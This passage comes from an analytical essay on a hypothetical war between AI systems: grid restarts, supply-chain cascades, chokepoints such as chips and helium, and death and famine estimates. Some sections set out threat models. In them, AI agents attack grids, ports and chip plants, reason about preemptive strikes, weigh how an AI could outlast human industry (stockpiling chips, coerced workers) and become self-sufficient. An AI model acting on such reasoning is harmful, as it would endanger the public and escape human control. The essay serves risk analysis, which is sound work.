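The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Its old communications equipment had become unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, while a contractor was installing a new router. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had separate faults a few days later.

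Many people blamed AI for the outages. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said an unnamed contact in the tech industry suspected it, though Mullin was also 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage, and the head of the FAA said he had "zero evidence" of any link to AI. Users filed nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, but *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five.

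AI may still have contributed indirectly. Experts told Walker that companies are hurrying to update old software because AI models have become so good at finding flaws in it, and hurried updates cause accidents. Rumours also spread, including a manipulated video of President Trump announcing a blackout, and shoppers bought emergency supplies. If a few unrelated faults can cause this much confusion, officials in the first hours of an AI war might find it very hard to tell attacks from accidents.

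### Restarting a dead grid

The Iberian blackout began with a rise in voltage, which is to a power line roughly what pressure is to a water pipe. At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, generators in the Spanish province of Granada disconnected. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further. Another group of plants disconnected 19 seconds later and a third group one second after that. Within half a minute of the first loss, the whole peninsula was without power, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

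Spain and Portugal had automatic defences that disconnected some customers when generation fell short. These worked as planned but couldn't stop the collapse, because the underlying fault was high voltage, and disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage further. Other automatic equipment disconnected the peninsula from France, and the rest of Europe was not noticeably affected. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that a 49-member investigating panel had almost a year but couldn't establish why many of the plants had shut down. Investigators in a war would have less time and worse records.

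Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start their own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers begin with a few "black-start" stations, often hydroelectric, which can start without outside power. Each supplies a small, separate section of the grid, called an island, and operators add customers in small steps so that demand never exceeds supply. They then synchronise neighbouring islands and connect them.

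Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30, after some first attempts had failed and certain lines had repeatedly disconnected, according to Power Peak Digest. Electricity from France and Morocco also helped. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00 the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand.

These times are impressive, but the engineers had intact equipment, neighbours with power to spare and nobody trying to stop them. Some black-start units still failed, and Spain's competition regulator warned in October 2026 that the country has never fully tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Spain's 16 hours already exceeded the 12 hours of fuel that data centres must store.

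### What a war would add to an accident

Attackers can keep breaking things while crews make repairs, whereas an accident usually ends before repairs begin. Suppose an attacker disables 5 per cent of the working parts of a network each day and crews repair 10 per cent of the broken ones. The share of parts working settles at 67 per cent, where crews repair as many parts each day as the attacker disables. A second attacker of equal strength lowers this share to 50 per cent. If the two attackers also halve the speed of repairs, it falls to a third.

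| | Share of working parts disabled each day | Share of broken parts repaired each day | Working in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attacker | 5% | 10% | 67% |
| Two attackers | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Two attackers, slower repairs | 10% | 5% | 33% |

For comparison, the coupled networks in Buldyrev's model collapse when fewer than 61 per cent of nodes survive. The rates used here are invented, and real crews would learn to protect what they had repaired. Ukraine has kept its grid running through years of Russian missile and drone attacks, despite long blackouts, by making constant repairs and importing electricity from its neighbours. This is good evidence that even repeated physical attacks need not permanently destroy a grid, at least while other countries can help.

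In an AI war, each side would have its own reasons to attack, so a truce with one wouldn't protect the network from the other. Operators would also have to decide when to reconnect. Clearing every intruder from every computer first would prolong the blackout, but if they reconnected sooner, an agent still inside the system could switch everything off again.

An outage often disables the tools needed to repair it. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours, and engineers had trouble fixing it because the fault had also disabled their internal tools. Restarting a power grid after a total blackout, known as a black start, depends on operators being able to talk to distant power stations and on batteries that keep substation controls running for some hours. Agents fighting over communications could delay the restart until those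 batteries ran out, even without attacking a power station. Data backups are also vulnerable if they are connected to the network under attack. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, Maersk still had a copy of the data that controlled access to its network only because a power cut had taken a server in Ghana offline.

Damage can spread through shared software regardless of distance. A storm hits one region and leaves others able to send help, but the faulty CrowdStrike update reached every continent within minutes. That was one mistake in one product, and the company wanted to fix it. An AI agent that found a similar route into a widely used product could disable competing AI systems in many countries at once, along with the computers of everyone else who used the product.

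Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that security experts doubt this because the internet is fragmented and such a botnet would need so many resources. A complete takeover does seem much harder than Amodei's timetable suggests, but a fight over a few large cloud providers would require far less and would still harm bystanders badly.

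### What limits the damage

Differences in equipment stop many attacks from spreading. The CrowdStrike failure hardly affected China, where few companies use the product, and it didn't affect computers that weren't running Windows. Power companies use control equipment of many ages and makes, so a method that works against one may fail against the next. This variety protects them well against a worm, which repeats the same method everywhere, but less well against capable agents, which could study each system separately. That would take time and give defenders more chances to notice.

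Operators can also keep the machines that control physical equipment off the internet. This separation is rarely perfect, since engineers bring in laptops and install updates. It also doesn't guarantee continued service. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution, and deliveries stopped for several days.

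Manual operation best explains how quickly Ukraine recovered from the 2015 cyberattack on its power grid. Its substations still had switches that people could work by hand, and the power companies had staff who knew how to use them. A more automated grid may have fewer of both. When malware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, workers kept many plants going with paper instructions and manual controls, but the attack still cost the company roughly $70 million. People can run a substation or a furnace by hand more easily than a payment system that handles thousands of transactions a second.

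Modest spending on preparation can greatly reduce the damage. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated an attacker who disables the ten substations that matter most to European internet exchanges. Without extra protection, 12 per cent of the exchanges' sites go offline. If operators first give backup power to ten well-chosen substations, the figure falls to 3.4 per cent, even though the attacker can then pick new targets. But the best ten to protect against an attack are often the wrong ones to protect against a cascading failure, so operators have to decide which danger to prepare for.

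Lasting physical damage is hard to cause with a cyberattack because machines have protective devices that shut them down before they break. The best-known exception is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed years of work and detailed knowledge of one plant, and Iran soon replaced the machines. A second attack on the Ukrainian grid, in December 2016, cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would cause damage.

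More capable agents might need less time to prepare an attack than Stuxnet's makers did, and the shortage of spare parts would make each successful attack more serious. A blackout can also damage equipment that was not attacked. If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the molten metal hardens inside its cells, and restarting the plant can take months.

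## How damage would spread through supply chains, and whether it would restrain the fighters

When a blackout causes metal to harden inside an aluminium smelter, the damage soon affects firms that never lost power. A carmaker that buys the aluminium can work from its stocks for a few weeks before it stops too. The firms that supply its seats, tyres and glass then lose sales. An AI war could therefore close factories thousands of kilometres from any fighting. AI systems also depend on what factories make, so the prospect of this damage might give them a reason not to fight.

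### One missing part

A factory that lacks one essential input, such as a part, a material or a software service, usually can't finish its product. If a product needs 100 essential inputs, and each is available 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having all of them on a given day is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The factory would stand idle almost two days in three, although each input is missing less than four days a year.

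Real factories do much better because they keep stocks and can often buy elsewhere. If stocks cover nine-tenths of the time when an input would otherwise be missing, each input is available 99.9 per cent of the time, and the factory has all 100 inputs on about 90 per cent of days. If every input instead has a second, independent supplier, an input is missing only when both suppliers fail at once, and the factory has all 100 on 99 per cent of days.

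| | Each supplier delivers 99% of the time | Each supplier delivers 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stocks, one supplier for each input | 37% | 0.6% |
| Stocks cover nine-tenths of the missing time | 90% | 61% |
| Two independent suppliers for each input | 99% | 78% |

Even the figures in the 95 per cent column may be too optimistic for a war, because fighting would weaken both protections. Stocks cover only short interruptions. A factory with 20 days' supply of a part loses no production in a 15-day interruption, but a 60-day interruption stops it for 40 days. Two suppliers can fail together if both ship through the same port or take orders through the same cloud provider.

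Long shipping times delay both shortages and recovery. If a part spends 30 days at sea, deliveries continue for a month after the supplier shuts down and resume a month after it reopens. The worst shortages could therefore come after the fighting has ended.

Orders tend to overshoot as well. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and keeps 200 in stock. A shortage frightens the owner into wanting 400, so the shop orders 300 that week. Its wholesaler also keeps two weeks' sales in stock. If the wholesaler takes the order as a lasting rise in demand, it wants 600 in stock instead of 200, so it orders 700 from the factory, even though the shop's customers are still buying 100 a week. Once the shop has its extra stock, it goes back to ordering 100, and the wholesaler orders nothing for four weeks. Supply managers call this the bullwhip effect. AI purchasing agents could make it faster, particularly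 if many firms used copies of one model that all stocked up on the same morning.

### How far a shock travels

Natural disasters are the best evidence on how supply shocks spread, because they strike some firms and spare others for reasons unrelated to business. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) studied the earthquake that struck north-east Japan in March 2011, and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed. It used a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of roughly half of all Japanese firms to compare the sales growth of firms with links to the disaster area with that of firms further away in the network.

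| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth the following year |
| --- | --- |
| Its customer | 3.8 percentage points |
| Its supplier | 3.1 points |
| Its customer's customer | 2.8 points |
| Its supplier's supplier | 2.1 points |

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and their own growth fell by 2.2 points. If the harm had stayed there, national growth would have fallen by about 0.1 points (2.2 × 0.046). Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy and estimated the actual effect at 0.47 points. Without trading links between firms inside and outside the area, the model's estimate is 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage.

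Half a point of growth is a modest loss for one of the worst disasters ever to strike a rich country. The loss was limited partly because firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to find new ones. But the location of the damage also matters a great deal. Carvalho and colleagues modelled an earthquake in Tokai, a hub of Japanese manufacturing, and found that it could cut growth by up to 2.17 points. They put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at more than 10 per cent. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system could choose to strike a hub.

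Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States. They could link suppliers to buyers because listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of their sales. When a disaster struck a supplier's home county, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40 of their own, presumably because a cheap part can hold up a much more expensive product.

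The customers suffered significantly only if the supplier made a specialized product, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by the supplier's research spending, its patents and whether its goods trade on open markets. A company that needs a patented valve has to wait for it, because it can't turn to another supplier as it could for ordinary steel. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too. Sales did not later rise above normal to make up for the loss, so the missed sales seem to be permanently lost, even though orders may overshoot after a shock.

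Damage from a cyberattack can spread in the same way. An attack in September 2025 forced the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. In all these cases, most of the economy was still working and could supply the firms in trouble, so the measured effects are a poor guide to an attack on many hubs at once.

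### The helium shortage of 2026

War has cut off supplies of helium, which chip plants use to draw heat away during production and can hardly replace. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026, during the war with Iran, trapped a third of the world's supply in the Persian Gulf. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces this helium. Qatar expected to need at least three years to fully restore the complex, and helium's spot price tripled.

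Taiwan's chipmakers looked badly exposed because they had bought nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). Helium is also hard to stockpile because the liquid lasts only about 45 days in its transport tanks before it boils off (*Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh), although suppliers also hold reserves in underground salt caverns. A physicist told Marketplace that neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

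Yet nine months into the shortage, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace hadn't heard of any company closing a plant. SK Hynix, a large South Korean chipmaker, said it had ample stocks and several suppliers. American helium exports rose by 70 per cent. The shortage did affect some smaller users. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* reports that a University of Chicago laboratory's supplier offered it half of the previous year's amount. Chipmakers, which use a fifth of the world's helium, can probably outbid a university for it.

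Stocks and substitution worked here, which is evidence against the claim that one broken link stops the whole chip industry. But switching to American helium has created a new weak point, as Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and the American government sold its own helium reserve in 2024. The industry would have fewer alternatives in a second shock than it had in the first, and in an AI war the second might come within a week.

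### The chokepoints most at risk

Helium supply is one of many chokepoints, which are stages of production or transport with few or no substitutes. An AI war would put some chokepoints especially at risk because AI systems would be fighting for control of them or using them to fight.

Advanced chips are the most obvious weak point in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, in plants that take years to build. Much of what its engineers know isn't written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

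These plants depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, and the blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, counts more than 5,000 ASML suppliers. If ASML shut down, existing machines would keep printing chips until they needed a part that only ASML could provide, so the harm would build slowly at first but last a long time.

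Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines, are slow to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order, some weigh hundreds of tonnes, and buyers often wait two years or more. A grid can usually cope with losing one, but if it lost twenty, the length of the shortage would depend largely on manufacturers' waiting lists. New data centres also need transformers, so AI developers would compete with damaged cities for them.

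An attack on a port's software can stop the port. A modern container terminal needs a computer system to track its containers, and staff can't easily replace it with paper when thousands of containers arrive each day. In July 2023 criminals disabled the system at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, and stopped container handling for more than two days. Nagoya recovered so fast because the cranes, ships and containers were undamaged. An AI agent could cause the same kind of stoppage to delay a rival's shipment of chips, which would delay every other shipment through the port too.

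Cloud providers rent out computing power, and many logistics firms, banks and factories run their software on it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, divides each of its regions into several zones with separate power and buildings, so that one accident can't stop them all. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf and knocked out two of the three zones in one region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Separate zones protect customers well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but much less against an enemy who can attack several zones at the same time.

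### Why data centres and chip plants would draw fire

The strikes in the Gulf were the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and that it expected a slow recovery because the damage was physical (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. The American military used Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to run an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its work.

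Data centres were one kind of target among many in that war, but an attacker in an AI war would have much more reason to hit them, because its opponent would be running there. Few data centres are reserved for one AI system, and an attack that knocks out a shared one also knocks out other customers' systems, such as payroll and hospital records. Customers can move to machines elsewhere, as Amazon helped some to do when drones disrupted its Bahrain service again later in March (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026)). That works only while there is spare capacity somewhere safe.

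Chip plants matter for a different reason. They determine who will be strong next year. Suppose A has 60 units of compute and B has 40, and a plant is about to deliver 40 more units to B and 10 to A. B will then lead by 80 units to 70, unless A destroys the plant and keeps its lead of 60 to 40. Both sides would lose the new chips, but the attack would prevent the kind of shift in power that can make a preventive war worthwhile.

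B would want to protect the chip plant, and A might prefer to capture it. But software can't seize a chip plant the way it can seize a server, because the plant is of little use without engineers willing to run it. This makes destroying the plant relatively more attractive to a side that fears what its rival will do with the chips.

Attacks on other targets, such as the power grid, would also disrupt chip plants. Manufacturers cut chips from silicon discs called wafers, which spend weeks going through hundreds of steps, and a brief loss of power can ruin the wafers in progress. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut in the Japanese city of Yokkaichi disrupted memory-chip production there for about a month.

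### The argument from dependence

All this damage would hurt the AI systems too. AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, made this point about a more extreme scenario, in which an AI system suddenly kills every human. AI Impacts argues that the system would probably be killing itself, for these reasons:

1. An AI system needs electricity from a grid that people operate, and the grid's parts break and need replacing.
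2. The graphics processors it runs on last about five to seven years.
3. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the necessary knowledge passes from engineer to engineer through experience.
4. A system that kills the people who do this work therefore destroys what keeps it running.

AI Impacts argues that even a very capable system that worked out how to do everything itself couldn't be sure of succeeding without practising, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying. The system might persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but it would need nearly all of them, and they live in many countries. AI Impacts concedes that an AI system with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival. Such a system would also have less reason to seek power, though murder-suicide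 happens among humans.

One reader objected that the essay lacks a serious attempt to solve the problem from the AI system's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. A system could, for example, stockpile chips or run fewer copies of itself to make them last. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the system would be doomed, but stockpiles would only delay its need for a working industry.

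By this argument, rival AI systems would hold back because destroying industry would ruin them both. In Fearon's terms, such losses widen the bargaining range. In the earlier example, where the agents had little to lose, the range ran only from 0.58 to 0.63. If each agent would also lose 0.10 from shortages of chips and spare parts, the range widens to 0.48 to 0.73, and small misjudgements no longer lead to war.

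The argument is weaker for war than in its original setting. Killing everyone would remove the workers an AI system needs, but a war might destroy a tenth of industry and leave the rest. AI systems also don't depend on everything that people do. They need power stations, chip plants and the workers who run them, but not the local supermarket. An AI system that cared only about its own supplies could spare the power lines to its data centre and let a neighbouring town lose power.

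### How soon each loss would hurt

Dependence restrains an agent only if the loss comes soon enough to matter to it. These are rough estimates for a system in an ordinary data centre:

| What the AI system needs | When it would feel the loss |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity | At once, or when the generators run out of fuel |
| People to operate and repair the building | Within days or weeks |
| Spare parts | Within weeks or months |
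| New chips | Over several years |

If each chip lasts six years and the chips in use are evenly spread in age, 83 per cent would still work one year after all production stopped, and half would still work after three. An agent trying to win a contract by Friday has no reason to care about lost production unless its principal has told it to. Even an agent with long-term goals might accept the loss of a chip plant, since its rivals would get no new chips either and its relative position could stay the same. Agents should therefore be much more reluctant to damage the grid around their own machines than to damage chip plants.

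An advantage from striking first can also outweigh later costs. In the earlier example, this advantage was worth 0.30 and war would cost the two sides a combined 0.25, so no peaceful split was stable. If damage to industry raised their combined costs to 0.35, a stable split would exist. But if better weapons then raised the first striker's advantage to 0.40, the same dependence on industry would no longer be enough to make a peaceful split stable.

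The restraint also weakens once a side thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose A would lose 30 units of supplies in a war, no matter who started it, and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that B will attack. If A waits, its expected loss is 24 units. Attacking first raises that by only 6, to 30, and may greatly improve A's chance of winning.

Agents may also misjudge what they depend on. Few companies know who supplies their suppliers' suppliers, yet the Japanese earthquake hurt firms two links away in the supply chain almost as badly as direct customers. An agent that shut down a foreign gas terminal to cut off a rival's electricity might not realise that its own next generation of chips relied on helium from the same site. Better planning would help, but much of the information about supply chains is secret or has never been written down. The agents in Anthropic's code fight and in the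 Hugging Face attack acted on false beliefs about much simpler situations.

### When one side needs industry less

Rivals rarely depend on industry to the same degree. AI system A might have its own power station, a warehouse of spare chips and machines in several countries, while system B rents servers by the hour. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 1 to each of them, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and the damage from war would lose A 0.05 and B 0.40. Any deal that gives A a share between 0.55 and 1.00 is then better than war for both. The range is wide, so they can still settle, but B may have to give up nearly everything. A has a reason to threaten the grid because B needs it more.

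B's best defence would be to build its own reserves, and A would do the same if B got ahead. Each step would make sense for the side that took it, but the combined effect would be to remove their shared interest in keeping the public grid and ordinary factories running.

Economic dependence between states has not always prevented war. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies relied so heavily on each other. Britain and Germany were among each other's biggest trading partners when they went to war four years later, and Britain soon used a naval blockade to exploit Germany's need for imports. Angell was largely right about the costs, but the governments fought anyway, partly because many people expected a short war. One case can't show how often trade keeps the peace, but it shows that very large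 costs to both sides may not be enough to prevent war.

### When robots could end the dependence

The restraint would disappear if AI systems could run an industrial economy by themselves. Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI systems that, together with robots, mines, factories and power stations, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee, who debated her later, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

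Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. He says human hands have a far better sense of touch, and a robot that needs a repair every week costs too much to replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He also notes that the small wheeled robots that deliver lunches on an American campus seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere.

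Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that workers have never written down. Cotra expects chip companies to train AI systems on their engineers' skills because this would be profitable, and expects more capable systems to learn the rest by trial and error. Lee suspects that cheap specialised machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of each job, with a person nearby to do the remainder. These people would be needed at mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world, so there would still be many of them.

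The figures for 2026 support parts of both views. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Most of these robots do one task in one place. Shipments of humanoid robots passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, but Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent were for entertainment, data collection and research. Only 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics. Shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September. Service work such as guiding visitors drove the growth, and industrial use was still mainly trials, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

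Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If makers ship about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and yearly shipments then double every year, they will have shipped about 50 million by the end of 2035, close to Cotra's ten-year date. If shipments double only every two years, the total will be under 4 million. Either total would equal that many workers only if no robot broke down and each could replace a person, which a robot that greets theme park visitors is far from able to do. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that yearly shipments of advanced robots could pass 1 million by the early 2030s, roughly in line with the faster path.

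This evidence suggests that AI systems will keep needing people for at least the next few years. But that need could restrain them less long before they become fully self-sufficient, because a fighter only has to outlast its rival. People could also do the work that AI systems still can't. Rodriguez, introducing an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes unskilled workers being coached through construction jobs by a superintelligent system over the phone. An AI system that could teach any willing person to repair a power station would no longer need the engineers who know how to do it today. Cotra warns that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, volunteers or coerced workers might be enough.

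Rodriguez also expects enormous pressure to build such an economy, since whoever does so first would gain a great military advantage. The most dangerous time may then be when one rival is about to stop needing ordinary industry and the other is not. The leader would soon have little to lose from a war that wrecked the public grid, and the follower would have a reason to attack the leader's robot factories while the leader still depended on the grid.

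## When disruption becomes catastrophe, and what limits it

The same attack on a power grid can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how long people go without electricity and who is left to help them. Whether an AI war would be catastrophic also depends on how catastrophe is defined.

### Where to draw the line

In a 2011 assessment of threats to the country, the US government counted a flood, or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, as a national-level event if it caused direct losses above $100 million. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the higher figure to $1.4 billion for inflation and uses it to separate minor losses of control over AI from serious ones. The CrowdStrike failure cost almost four times the adjusted figure, yet few people would call it a catastrophe.

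Stix and colleagues also rate scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. The distinction is useful, but they measure both by cost, so a short disaster and a long one get the same scores if they cost the same.

Deaths are a better measure. Maas and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths across several regions excludes every cyberattack so far, but an AI war could pass it without ending civilisation. Extinction would mean 8,000 times as many deaths, with no recovery. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, but by about 1950 most of western Europe was producing more than it had before the war.

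A local outage could grow into something much worse only if certain things went wrong along the way.

| Outcome | How long it lasts | What would make it worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local outage | Hours | Backup fuel runs out before crews restore power |
| Regional blackout | Days or weeks | Neighbouring regions can't send fuel, food and crews |
| National breakdown | Months | Many countries lose the same equipment, and factories can't replace it |
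| Global loss of industry | Years | People can't grow enough food, or can't move it |
| Collapse of civilisation | Decades or longer | Something kills the survivors too |
| Extinction | For ever | |

Lancaster had only a short blackout because the rest of Britain could help. The biggest jump in the table is from a national breakdown to a global loss of industry, because the factories that make spare parts would then be disrupted too. If the world's grids lost 5,000 large transformers and manufacturers could supply 1,000 replacements a year, replacing them all would take five years. It would take ten if the manufacturers had power only half the time.

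### How people die when services fail

A power cut kills some people within hours, such as patients at home whose breathing machines have no batteries. When New York lost power for about a day in August 2003, roughly 90 more people died than usual, according to a study by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell. Cold and heat kill others within days. Texas counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost electricity. Most died of hypothermia, and some of carbon monoxide poisoning after trying to keep warm with generators or car engines.

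Hospitals have generators, but they also need water, oxygen, clean supplies and staff who can get to work. About half a million Americans get kidney dialysis, usually three times a week, and each session uses more than 100 litres of purified water. Most of these patients would die within weeks without dialysis. People with type 1 diabetes would die soon after their insulin ran out.

Water pumps and treatment plants need power and regular deliveries of chemicals. If sewage gets into drinking water, diseases such as cholera spread. War damage to water and sewage systems contributed to an epidemic in Yemen with about 2.5 million suspected cases after 2016. About 4,000 people died. The share was small because drinking clean water mixed with salts and sugar saves most patients. Without treatment, severe cholera can kill half of those who catch it. Losing clean water and medical supplies together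 is therefore much deadlier than losing either alone.

Months without essential services can be deadly. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 without water during the rest of that year, according to a Harvard-led survey. Respondents blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care. The government had counted 64 deaths, but researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in roughly the first five months.

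That is about 9 deaths for every 10,000 inhabitants. At the same rate, a breakdown would have to affect 1.1 billion people to kill a million. The rate in an AI war could be lower, because software doesn't destroy houses. It could also be much higher, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, and such help might not be available in an AI war. At ten times the rate, a breakdown affecting 110 million people would kill a million.

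### Food without industry

Hunger would kill more slowly but could kill far more people. Most city shops hold only a few days' food and depend on lorries, which need fuel. Farms need fuel too, and roughly half the world's people eat food grown with nitrogen fertiliser from factories.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that David Denkenberger co-founded, studies how to feed people after such a collapse. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), written partly by ALLFED researchers, considers worldwide damage to electricity grids, for example from solar storms or cyberattacks. It uses a statistical model to estimate how much maize, rice, soya and wheat farmers could grow without their usual machinery, fertiliser and pesticides. If people rationed the remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the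 first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48 per cent once the stocks were gone. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose much less.

Even these losses need not leave the world short of calories. Of every 100 calories in the world's crops, people eat about 55 directly and feed 36 to animals, according to a 2013 estimate by Emily Cassidy and colleagues. The animals return about 4 as meat, milk and eggs, so people get about 59 in total. The remaining 9 go mainly to biofuel. If yields fell by 40 per cent, the 60 calories left would give people about as much as they get now, provided they ate all of it directly instead of using some for feed and fuel.

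But the food would be in the wrong places. A region that had grown just enough to feed itself and then lost 75 per cent of its crops would have 25 calories for every 59 it needed, enough for about two in five of its people. The rest would depend on ships, ports, trains and lorries, and on farmers elsewhere willing to sell.

Cuba and North Korea both lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser after 1990. Cubans ploughed with oxen, planted vegetables in the cities and shared out food through an existing ration system. The average adult lost about 5 kilograms, and poor diets damaged the eyesight or nerves of some 50,000 people, but there was no mass famine. In North Korea, where floods also ruined harvests, famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison is rough, since Cuba has a better climate for farming, but it suggests that distribution and government decisions can matter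 as much as the loss of supplies.

Places that already rely little on industry would be better off. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, concludes that farmers who use few purchased fertilisers or pesticides could probably maintain their current output. Plentiful wood would also help, because people can burn it or turn it into gas for engines. A stockpile of essential industrial goods would give people time to find local replacements.

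With its industry intact, a rich country might even feed itself without farming. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that the United States could feed its whole population on edible microbes and synthetic food. This would take about 16 per cent of its yearly natural gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of new industrial plants. Stored food might still run out before the plants were ready, and several of the estimates are uncertain. More importantly, an AI war might destroy the gas supplies, grids and factories that this plan needs.

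### Putting a price on the damage

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on AI risk but found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to price. These are some of their estimates:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months of blackouts in the United States and the European Union | $0.8–3.7 trillion | 5 to 15 per cent of demand goes unmet, at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour |
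| A conflict that disrupts trade | $1–10 trillion | Two earlier estimates for a war over Taiwan |
| Paralysis of infrastructure across the United States | $1.3–25.4 trillion | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country |
| Human extinction | $487–600 trillion | The world's total wealth, and an earlier estimate that values each life at $50,000 |

(Stix and colleagues print the lowest blackout figure as $0.82 billion, but their own multiplication gives $0.82 trillion.)

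The trade conflict scenario is the closest of these to an AI war. In it, an American military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones to jam communications. Both countries then mobilise AI-run systems, which misinterpret each other until people lose control. The estimated loss ranges from about 1 per cent of world output to about 10 per cent, or $10 trillion. Both estimates leave out the direct costs of the fighting, so even the higher one could be too low.

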